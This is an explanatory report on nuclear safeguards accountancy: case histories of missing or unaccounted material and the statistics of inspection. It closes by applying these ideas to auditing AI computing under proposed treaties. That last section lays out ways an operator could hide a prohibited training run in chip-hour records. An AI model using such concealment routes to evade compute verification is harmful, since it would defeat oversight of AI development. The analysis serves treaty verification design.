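Those systems did produce warnings. The laboratory found uranium in the sump in August 2004, but a computer link was down, and nobody entered the faxed result into the management system until the leak was discovered. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that the sump's level indicator had produced more than 100 spurious alarms in nine months, and that operators had investigated two of them. Staff thought a major leak in a new, fully welded plant was so unlikely that they suspected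 errors in the paperwork.

Burrows and colleagues report that the operator's control system records also showed a growing gap between the volume of liquid leaving the centrifuge tank and the volume reaching the accountancy tank. Comparing the two volumes could have narrowed the search to the pipework between these tanks. However, operators did not routinely look at these records, and the gap became noticeable only late in the leak.

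The pipe fractured from metal fatigue, and the accounting had contributed to it. The tanks hung from weighing devices so that staff could measure their contents accurately. Because of concerns about earthquakes, the builders had removed blocks that stopped the tanks from swinging. From 1996, operators also mixed the liquid for longer, and in partly filled tanks, to see whether this would improve measurement accuracy. The extra movement eventually broke the pipe.

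By June 2005 the operator had pumped the liquid back into tanks. None had escaped from the building's secondary containment. The outcome at THORP was unusually clear because investigators found the missing material in one place and could sample it.

### Hold-up: Tokai, 1994, and Cadarache, 2009

Plants that make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxide produce fine dust, which settles inside the sealed glove boxes where staff handle the powder. At the plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up this way by 1994.

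The operator knew roughly where the plutonium was and had estimated the amount with radiation detectors, but the estimate was not precise enough to rule out a diversion. If such an estimate has a standard deviation of 12 percent, for example, the standard deviation for 70 kg is 8.4 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity. The operator cleaned out the equipment and by late 1996 had reduced the hold-up to less than 10 kg. At 12 percent, the standard deviation would then be less than 1.2 kg.

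The plutonium fuel plant in Cadarache, in southern France, stopped commercial production in 2003. The operator had estimated the dust in the glove boxes at about 8 kg, but in October 2009 it told the French nuclear safety authority that workers dismantling the plant had already recovered about 22 kg and that the total could reach 39 kg. The authority suspended the dismantling because of the risk of an accidental chain reaction.

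If the total really was 39 kg, the operator had left 31 kg out of its estimate. The plant had recorded that plutonium as received, so omitting it from the recorded stock should have raised cumulative MUF by 31 kg, unless errors elsewhere offset it. Neither possibility is reassuring, because either dust in the plant looked like a theft, or the books balanced while nearly four significant quantities were not where the records put them.

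### Measurement bias and old records: Tokai, 2003, and the US accounts

Reprocessing plants rely on reactor calculations for their first estimate of the plutonium in the fuel they receive, and a small bias in these can add up over decades. In January 2003, the Japanese government reported that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. This was about 3 percent of the roughly 6.9 tonnes in the fuel, and nearly 26 significant quantities.

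In April, the government reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay. An auditor can recalculate the decay, but the waste figure depends on samples from tanks. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1 percent of the total, so a modest bias in the reactor calculations could explain it. But it is also more than seven significant quantities, and an auditor who had only the totals could not rule out a theft of that size.

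The US government has a much larger gap in its plutonium accounts. In 1996 it reported a cumulative *inventory difference*, the American term for MUF, of 2.8 tonnes out of the 111.4 tonnes it had produced or acquired since 1944. That is 2.5 percent, or 350 significant quantities. A later edition of the accounts, covering the period to 2009, gave 2.4 tonnes. Likely causes include overestimates of production in early reactors, hold-up, poor measurements of waste and bookkeeping errors. Much of the material has since gone into weapons, nuclear tests or waste, so nobody can remeasure it to determine how much each cause contributed.

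Old accounts can also change because somebody reclassifies the entries. In 1977, US agencies published inventory differences for plutonium and enriched uranium that did not match figures they had given Congress. *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that most of the change came from the Department of Energy's revisions. The department had removed entries that were not MUF and separated low enriched from highly enriched uranium, which changed the published differences without any material being found or lost.

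### Never resolved: Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, began operating a uranium plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in 1957. It made fuel for power reactors, naval reactors and an experimental nuclear rocket, using uranium that belonged to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which also regulated the plant. In early 1965, the commission's inspectors found a shortage of highly enriched uranium during a routine inventory.

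In November, the Atomic Energy Commission sent a team to reconstruct the plant's accounts back to its opening. The commission's *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966) gives the result.

| | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Received since 1957 | 14,693 |
| Shipped | 13,993 |
| In stock on 31 October 1965 | 522 |
| Total loss | 178 |
| Estimated losses from known causes | 84.2 |
| Unexplained | 93.8 |

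NUMEC had reported losses of only 149 kg. The unexplained amount was 0.64 percent of receipts, or nearly four significant quantities if all of it was highly enriched.

The team made its own list of about 2,300 entries in the stock and reweighed a random sample of 146 items. Six had discrepancies that evaporation and other recognised causes could not explain. That proportion would suggest about 95 in the whole stock, although many entries were residues with little uranium. The team accepted the six discrepancies because its sampling plan allowed up to twelve. Under the zero-defect rule that the IAEA later adopted, one would have been enough to start an investigation.

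The team also looked for uranium that NUMEC had not counted. The plant was storing 731 used air filters, 704 of which were not listed in its inventory. The team scanned the filters with a gamma detector and estimated that they held about 6.5 kg of uranium-235. To check the method, another plant recovered the uranium from 22 of them. NUMEC also dug up two pits of buried waste, and the team put the recoverable uranium-235 from the larger find at about 5.5 kg. These finds are part of the 522 kg in the table, so the 178 kg loss is what remained after the search.

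The known losses were mostly estimates. The largest were 58 kg in liquid waste and 16 kg in gas from the stacks. To calculate the liquid waste figure, the team had to assume an average enrichment for years of discharges. NUMEC had no data on uranium that left on laundry and shoes, so the team allowed 5 kg based on experience at a different plant. The team considered its total conservative. NUMEC later argued that further processing losses could account for the other 93.8 kg.

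Measurement error could explain some of the gap. The commission's report gives no overall uncertainty for the balance. If the uncertainty was 0.3 percent, the value the IAEA now expects for uranium fuel fabrication, one standard deviation would be 44 kg on 14,693 kg. The unexplained amount would then be about two standard deviations and the total loss about four. Apollo also processed scrap, so its uncertainty was probably larger.

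NUMEC generally recorded losses only when it closed a contract, and for years it entered the amount it had estimated when bidding for the work instead of a measured one. Better records might have shown when and where the uranium disappeared. McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues (1978), in *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations*, quote a 1967 government audit in which the auditors could not establish when or how the losses had occurred, but thought they had built up over several years.

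The losses continued. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* introduces a collection of declassified documents, including a 1982 letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that gives a cumulative difference of 463 kg of uranium-235 from 1957 to 1978. Workers recovered 95 kg while decommissioning the plant, and measurements indicated another 31 kg in its walls and floors, so more than a quarter of the 463 kg had never left the site. The remaining 337 kg appears to include losses to waste that the 1966 survey had treated as known, so not all of it is unexplained.

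### The evidence for and against theft at Apollo

Suspicion fell on Israel, which was developing nuclear weapons in the 1960s. NUMEC did business with Israeli organisations, and its president, Zalman Shapiro, had frequent contact with Israeli officials. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, conclude that Israel took the uranium. They argue that NUMEC lost a much larger share of its material than comparable firms, that lax security made theft easy, and that the company regularly sent nuclear shipments to Israel which the Atomic Energy Commission did not check. Four Israelis with links to the intelligence services also visited the plant in 1968. (Gilinsky and Mattson put the missing amount at more than 330 kg by 1968. The government total in Mattson's document collection is 269 kg by then, and reaches 345 kg only over the plant's whole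 life.)

The most specific evidence comes from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which, according to several officials, found traces in Israel of highly enriched uranium from a US enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. The traces could have an innocent explanation, since the United States had legally supplied Israel with enriched uranium for a research reactor. Mattson replies that this fuel was 93 percent enriched, while the traces were 97.7 percent enriched, a level that Portsmouth produced only for naval fuel of the kind NUMEC processed. If the 97.7 percent figure is right, it is strong evidence that US naval material reached Israel, but the CIA has not released the analysis.

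In 1980, a former employee of the plant told the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that one night in 1965 he had seen people loading containers of the kind used for highly enriched uranium onto a truck. He said the shipping papers listed Israel as the destination. He came forward after the plant's new owner had fired him, and it is unclear why the FBI did not pursue his account.

The commission's survey team, however, found no evidence of theft and noted that no identifiable container had ever gone missing. Charles Keller, who had led the commission's outside checks on the plant's accounts, thought NUMEC had probably lost most of the uranium through careless handling. He believed that removing 50 kg would have needed a great deal of collusion, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff later concluded that it would have been relatively easy. Shapiro denied any diversion, and the Justice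 Department never charged him.

Hardly anyone looked for evidence in the 1960s, so the lack of it is less informative than it seems. The FBI interviewed Shapiro in 1966 about his foreign contacts but did not ask about the missing uranium. According to Gilinsky and Mattson, the FBI was first told to investigate the disappearance a decade after the 1965 inventory. The survey team had not independently confirmed the quantities in NUMEC's foreign shipments either. In February 1966, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff told its commissioners that a shipper working with a foreign government could, in theory, export more than the records showed. The accounting system depended on honesty and might not reveal the excess.

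Later reviews did not settle the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) quotes a 1978 review that could not determine whether a diversion had taken place. The CIA and the FBI had refused to give the reviewers documents they needed. A White House official whom the CIA had briefed the year before called the agency's case "persuasive, though not conclusive".

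The accounts were consistent with either carelessness or theft. Keller thought carelessness was more likely, but he added that a thief would choose exactly this kind of plant, with poor handling and poor records. If someone had taken 50 kg, the poorly measured discharges would have hidden the loss. A more accurate calculation from the same records could not show which explanation was right.

Some of the uranium may still be in the ground. *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) suggests that digging up the company's old waste dump may be the only way to find out. A large find would considerably weaken the case for theft. If the dump held little, the uranium could still have left the plant through the drains, up the stack or on a truck.

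## What checks on declared accounts can and cannot establish

At Sellafield, Tokai and Apollo, investigators were looking for material that appeared in the books. A state that wants a weapon can also keep material out of the books, so the IAEA has to ask whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is *correct* if the declared material is there in the stated amount and form, and *complete* if it includes everything the state had to declare.

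The duty to declare extends to activities under a state's control abroad, according to the IAEA glossary. But inspectors draw their samples from lists that the state supplies, so even measuring every listed container perfectly would not reveal an undeclared building. Matching exporters' and importers' reports can expose an unrecorded shipment, but not uranium that the state mined itself.

### What a clean result means

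An inspection plan with a 95 percent detection probability gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding something wrong if a diverter has taken the goal amount. If they find nothing wrong, that does not make them 95 percent certain that nothing is missing. To work out how likely it is that somebody has taken the goal amount, they also need an estimate of that likelihood from before the inspection, called a *prior*.

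Take 10,000 plants and suppose that diverters have removed the goal amount from 100 of them, a prior of 1 percent. Inspectors detect 95 of these diversions and miss five. If there are no false alarms, the 9,900 honest plants also pass. Five of the 9,905 clean results are therefore wrong, or 0.05 percent. In general, with a prior p and a false alarm probability of zero,

P(diversion, given a clean result) = p × beta / (p × beta + 1 − p)

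The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior and on the plan.

| Prior | After a clean result, 95% detection probability | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% | 44% |

The bottom row is the only one in which a 95 percent plan leaves inspectors about 95 percent certain that nobody has taken the goal amount. There is no agreed way to choose the prior for a particular state, so two governments that disagreed before an inspection can reasonably still disagree after it finds nothing wrong.

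The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1 percent and a false alarm probability of 5 percent, inspections of the 10,000 plants would produce 95 real alarms and 495 false ones. Only about one alarm in six would be real, which is one reason to check for a leak or a bad calibration before accusing anyone of theft.

The figure of 0.05 percent also applies only to the diversion that the plan was designed to detect. Suppose three violations are possible, each with a prior probability of 1 percent: removing the whole goal amount from declared items, removing a tenth of that amount, and running a secret programme with undeclared material. For the smaller removal, the attribute sampling formula gives a 0.05^0.1, or 74 percent, chance of a clean result.

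| What is going on | Before the inspection | Chance of a clean result | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 97% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Goal amount taken from declared items | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| A tenth of the goal amount taken | 1% | 74% | 0.75% |
| Secret programme with undeclared material | 1% | 100% | 1.01% |

The chance of some violation falls only from 3 to 1.8 percent. The chance of a secret programme rises slightly, because the inspection has made one of the alternatives less likely. Five clean inspections, each with a new sample, would lower the third row to about 0.2 percent but leave the last row at about 1 percent.

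### When the risk of being caught deters a diversion

The calculation above treats the prior probability of diversion as fixed, but inspections can lower it. A government that expects inspectors to catch it may never try to divert material, so an inspection plan can be useful even if it would miss many diversions.

A simple model shows when the risk of detection deters diversion. Let G be what a successful diversion is worth to the state, L what the state loses if it is caught and punished, and p the probability of detection. Diversion is unattractive if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G, or equivalently if p is greater than G/(G + L). If L is four times G, p must exceed 20 percent, which is the IAEA's "random low" level. The threshold rises to 80 percent if G is four times L. Nobody can measure G or L, and a government that believes it needs a bomb to survive may set G extremely high.

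In the model, punishment always follows detection. If it follows only one time in four, and the state otherwise keeps what it took, a 90 percent chance of detection deters no better than a 22.5 percent chance would if punishment were certain. Inspectors can improve their sampling, but the response to a detection depends on governments.

Random sampling also depends on the state not knowing in advance which items inspectors have selected. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, say that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask.

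A state deterred from one route to a weapon may take another. If, for example, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting diversion from declared stores but only a 30 percent chance of finding a secret plant, a state that wants a weapon will consider the secret plant. The plant poses the same problem as a weak stratum, except that it does not appear in the declared accounts.

### Iraq: declared fuel in order, undeclared enrichment next door

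Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at sites that Iraq had not declared, scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium. The inspectors had no samples from this work because Iraq had left it out of its accounts.

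The programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. The inspectors used intelligence from defectors and overhead imagery to decide where to look, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away large magnets from the enrichment equipment. Seized documents and environmental samples later revealed much of the rest of the programme.

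Iraq also had a plan that material accounting was better suited to catch. In August 1990 the government started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel, and hoped to do so between inspections. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. If the plan had succeeded, a count at the next inspection would have revealed the loss, but perhaps too late to prevent a weapon.

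*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq's near success in building nuclear weapons in secret persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Under an *Additional Protocol*, a supplement to the safeguards agreement, a state gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, and it is politically much easier to inspect a suspect site. Inspectors still depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify such sites.

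Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the system works, because there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and a successful secret programme would not appear in the record.

### North Korea: plutonium of the wrong age

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, about 1 percent of a significant quantity, in a single operation in 1990. A balance calculated from this declaration could have closed perfectly even if it omitted other operations, because a state that leaves out a whole operation can leave out both the fuel that went in and the plutonium that came out.

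IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and had the traces analysed. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium from spent fuel. From then on it builds up again at a known rate:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

where t is the number of years since separation. (The formula ignores the much slower decay of the americium.) After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years 10, and after three years 16. The ratio does not depend on the size of the sample, so a speck of dust can date an operation that produced kilograms.

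The ages indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented as the product. US satellite images then showed what looked like two hidden waste stores. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

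Isotope measurements and imagery therefore showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. One way to find out was to measure the reactor's spent fuel. Its composition would show whether it had been there since the reactor started or had replaced an earlier load, which could have supplied undeclared plutonium. The IAEA wanted to select about 300 of the roughly 8,000 fuel rods from known positions. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor without allowing this, and nobody could reliably tell afterwards where each rod had been, so a sample could no longer show whether the fuel was the original load.

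### South Africa: reconstructing past production

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 after running a small enrichment plant for more than a decade without full inspections. The IAEA had to check the highly enriched uranium that the country declared and whether the country had ever made more.

In principle, inspectors can answer the second question with a uranium-235 balance. The uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed into a plant should equal the uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the *tails* (the depleted uranium left over). But a plant produces a great deal of tails, and an error of 0.02 percentage points in the enrichment of 100 tonnes of tails amounts to 20 kg of uranium-235, four-fifths of a significant quantity. Inspectors did at first find an apparent gap in the balance.

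They therefore went through the plant's operating records, which showed how it had run from day to day, including breakdowns and poor performance. They also questioned the people who had worked there. By 1993 the IAEA considered the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have produced.

In March 1993, President de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The declared stock included uranium from those weapons. Inspectors could measure the uranium to confirm its amount and enrichment, but not that it had come from weapons.

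Operating records resolved the question as far as any evidence could, but only because the government had given up its weapons and wanted the inspectors to believe that it had. It opened its sites and let staff talk to them. In a hostile state, inspectors would have had to consider whether someone had rewritten the records to match the declaration.

### Iran: a missing 10 kg and particles at undeclared sites

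In Iran, a discrepancy in material accounting helped to expose undeclared work about two decades after it took place. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) traces the discrepancy to experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where scientists made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. Iran later sent solid waste and metal from the laboratory to a conversion plant in Isfahan. When inspectors verified the dissolving of this material in March 2022, their figure did not match the 302.7 kg of natural uranium that Iran had declared.

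In February 2024, Iran corrected its reports, and the conversion plant's account balanced. But the correction meant that the waste had contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004, so the discrepancy was now in the laboratory's account. In May 2024, the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the material unaccounted for there.

According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA assessed a year later that the experiments had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, and that some of it went into neutron sources, devices that start the chain reaction in a weapon. The IAEA could not determine whether the metal was still missing, had been used up or had been mixed with declared material.

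Iran denies any imbalance. In its reply, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it points out that the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. The seal is good evidence that nobody removed anything after that date, but much weaker evidence about experiments that ended in 2000, because it cannot show that the declared contents were right when inspectors attached it.

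No sampling plan would have aimed to detect this 10 kg loss, because the significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, a thousand times as much. The loss mattered because it pointed to undeclared work.

The IAEA investigated four undeclared sites in Iran. It visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of man-made uranium at each. At Varamin, where it believes Iran ran a pilot plant for converting uranium until 2003, particles remained 16 years after most of the buildings were demolished. At Turquzabad, satellite images from November 2018 showed people scraping the ground. Samples taken three months later still contained enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms mainly in reactors. At Lavisan-Shian, the clean-up had been so thorough that the IAEA saw no point in another visit.

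Particles can show that nuclear material, or equipment contaminated with it, was once at a site, but not how much there was or who brought it. Iran blames sabotage for the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, and says the IAEA relied on forged documents from Israel. Intelligence did help direct the investigation, but the particles are separate evidence because the IAEA collected them itself. They are also consistent with the satellite images of demolition and of containers leaving. The IAEA has not accepted the sabotage explanation, which would have to account for several types of uranium at two sites.

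The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the agency's May 2025 assessment found clear evidence of violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme. This finding does not rule out such a programme. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material until Iran resumes doing so.

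### Iran since June 2025: a declared stock that nobody can check

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. If the whole stock were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

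This figure was well checked, but only for a single date. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the IAEA as the attacks began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. A year later, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles carried.

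The stock was still unverified at the time of the latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have not verified it for 17 months, although they should normally check such material every month. Their most recent inspection in Iran, in September, was at the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on low enriched fuel from Russia.

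The report also describes an unusual gap in completeness. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Renewed access might not settle the account. Suppose inspectors return and find 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Iran says the bombing destroyed the containers with the other 40.9 kg. The missing material would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Even a perfect measurement of the 400 kg could not show whether the rest was under the rubble, so inspectors would have to look for it there.

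The case also shows how slowly governments can respond once they have evidence. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 over undeclared material and activities. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, the first such report in 20 years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (ABC News, 2026). *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2026) says the Board postponed this mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran further chances to cooperate.

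Iran denies any non-compliance. Its foreign ministry blames the military attacks for Iran's refusal to admit inspectors (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the same four governments were still pressing Iran for access ten weeks after the referral. It is hard to draw a simple lesson about deterrence from these events. The formal response took 15 months, while the attacks began the day after the Board's finding and ended most of the inspections that might have shown where the uranium went.

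### Is accountancy the base of safeguards or a source of false assurance?

The IAEA template for safeguards agreements treats material accountancy as the measure of fundamental importance, with seals and cameras as complements. There is a good case for this, because accountancy makes it risky to take material from declared plants, which already have what a weapons programme needs. A state that avoids those plants has to build a secret supply, which takes longer and gives intelligence agencies more to find. Declarations also commit a state to figures that later evidence can contradict. The dust at Yongbyon was incriminating because North Korea had declared a single operation, and the waste from Jaber Ibn Hayan was incriminating because Iran had declared how much uranium it contained.

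The criticism of these checks is that Iraq passed inspections for years while running a large weapons programme. Baker's review supports this criticism of the older system. Better sampling at Tuwaitha would not have helped, and more precise results might even have made governments more confident that no such programme existed.

The criticism is right that people mistook a finding about declared material for a finding about the whole country, but accountancy is still needed. Without it, Iraq could have used its reactor fuel from the start. The IAEA now separates the two findings in its annual conclusions. For a state without an Additional Protocol, the agency concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It says this of *all* nuclear material only where a protocol is in force and a wider evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.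 That evaluation draws on satellite images, trade data, environmental samples and visits. Inspectors can calculate a detection probability for a store of 360 containers, but nobody can calculate an overall one for the wider evaluation, because there is no list of secret sites to sample.

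## Drawing up an auditable account of AI computing

Like nuclear safeguards, several proposals for limiting powerful AI systems begin with accounts that the regulated party keeps. These accounts record amounts of computing. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to gradually adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

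Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Computing is also easier to account for than the other inputs to AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data and algorithms take up little space and that electricity has many other uses, while large-scale AI work uses thousands of specialised chips for months.

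A satellite image can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are calculating, which the operator knows and often records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), cloud companies already log chip types, hours of use, power draw and network traffic for purposes such as billing and fraud detection.

### What operators would declare

Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations of which chips an organisation owns from declarations of how it uses them. Declarations of use would include model weights, training code, and the data used to train and run the models.

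| Declaration | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and connections between chips | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| Transfer notice | Any planned move of AI chips | At least 14 days before |
| Destruction certificate | Chips destroyed under supervision | After destruction |
| Training report | All code, all training data and estimated FLOP, for runs above 10²² FLOP | Before the run starts |
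| Workload declaration | What the chips are running | For the treaty's technical body to decide |

The register covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to report anything.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how such declarations could show that nobody has broken a limit. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets others verify it, and then argues that the remaining unverified *chip-hours* (one chip available for one hour) are too few for a prohibited training run. This amounts to two balances, one of chips and one of chip-hours.

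### The chip balance

A hypothetical data centre uses only H100s and closes its accounts every 90 days. It starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and disposes of 400, so its book inventory is 11,600, but an auditor counts 11,592, eight fewer.

Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so the difference between the recorded and physical counts should be exactly zero, as it should for fuel assemblies at a reactor. If eight chips were missing, comparing serial numbers would show which ones. Eight chips often make up one server, so staff may have returned a faulty server to the manufacturer and forgotten to record it.

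An operator could also hide working chips by recording them as scrap, much as a nuclear operator could hide material by recording a transfer to waste that nobody verifies. The draft treaty closes this gap by treating broken and surplus chips as functional until somebody has certified their destruction.

Eight missing chips pose little threat on their own. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so eight would need four. But if 100 data centres each lost eight chips and somebody connected all 800, they could reach that total in about two weeks.

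### The chip-hour balance

An operator can break the limit without removing a single chip, so the auditor also needs an account of their time:

unaccounted chip-hours = available hours − declared work − idle time − downtime

Suppose the deliveries and disposals all happened halfway through the 90 days. The data centre had 10,000 chips for the first 1,080 hours and 11,600 for the next 1,080, a total of 23.328 million chip-hours. The operator's records divide these as follows.

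| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 23,328,000 |
| Running existing models for users | 16,000,000 |
| Approved training runs | 900,000 |
| Weather simulation | 2,000,000 |
| Idle time | 2,400,000 |
| Downtime for faults and repairs | 1,700,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 328,000 |

The last row corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF). Failed jobs that nobody logged or a secret training run could explain it.

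To judge the size of the unaccounted time, the auditor needs a goal amount M. At the draft's assumed efficiency, a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 281,000 chip-hours, or about two years on 16 chips. The unaccounted time is more than enough for that run, though it is only 1.4 percent of the total. All 11,600 chips working together could do the run in about a day.

As with the D test, M has to be at least 3.3 standard deviations for a 95 percent chance of detection. The standard deviation of this balance could therefore be no more than 85,000 chip-hours, or 0.4 percent of the available time. That is almost as precise as the 0.3 percent that the IAEA expects for uranium fuel fabrication.

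The operator can leave the hours of a secret run unexplained and blame poor record-keeping, which corresponds to diversion into MUF. It can raise the figures for idle time and downtime by 7 percent, enough to cover all of M. Or it can list the secret run as something else, which corresponds to diversion into D.

### How many hours the declared work needed

The operator can also do real work and exaggerate how long it took. Chips never reach their theoretical top speed, because they spend time waiting for data or for each other. *Utilisation* is the share of that top speed that goes into calculations the model needs. Baker and colleagues report values from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. They propose crediting the operator with

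chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (theoretical operations per hour × utilisation)

In the example, suppose the operator says that running existing models took 16 million chip-hours at 30 percent utilisation. If utilisation was really 33 percent, the same work took about 14.5 million. The operator could secretly use the other 1.5 million, enough for five prohibited runs, without changing the bottom row of the table. Understating utilisation by about half a percentage point would be enough to hide one run.

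Baker and colleagues therefore want the auditor to assume a high utilisation. But if the auditor assumes 33 percent and an honest operator manages only 30, the operator cannot account for 1.5 million hours that it actually used. Its utilisation may be low for a good reason, since a service that has to answer users quickly often cannot use its chips at full efficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar data centres achieve, and helping operators to reach it. This would reduce false alarms, but it seems unlikely to bring the uncertainty down to half a percentage point.

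The operations themselves are awkward to count. Training programs often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result and fetching it later. A chip can therefore perform more operations than training the model requires, and an auditor has to decide how much repetition to accept.

### Records an auditor would reconcile

Each line of the two balances has documents behind it. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

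| Record | Other parties with evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders and shipping papers | Chip supplier, carrier | The supplier shipped 2,000 chips and the operator registered 1,800 |
| Repair tickets and destruction certificates | Repair firm, supervising inspectors | A server listed as broken was never repaired or destroyed |
| Scheduler logs, from the software that assigns jobs to chips | Usually nobody | A job ran for three days and does not appear in the declaration |
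| Customer bills | Customers | The operator declared work for a customer who never ordered it |
| Electricity bills | Power company | The site drew nearly full power in a week when half the chips were supposedly idle |
| Network logs | Network provider, for outside traffic | Chips declared as doing separate jobs exchanged data constantly, as they would in a joint training run |

The scheduler log is the most detailed of these records but also the easiest to falsify, because the operator controls it. It is like a weighing ticket that only the operator has seen. The supplier's invoices are better evidence, although Baker and colleagues warn that a chip vendor might collude with an operator, especially if both are in the same country.

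Electricity bills come from an outside source but are too coarse to verify the account alone. If a working chip draws 0.6 kilowatts more than an idle one, a secret run of size M would add 169 megawatt-hours. A site that averages 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, would use about 28,000 megawatt-hours over the 90 days. The secret run would therefore add 0.6 percent to the bill, and a spell of warm weather could add as much. Meters on individual servers would give a much better record of when chips were active.

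An auditor also has to combine records from different companies. Ansari notes that each cloud provider's billing data cover only its own services, and not the chips that developers keep on their own premises. A developer could split a training run among several providers, none of which would see anything unusually large.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material breaks down

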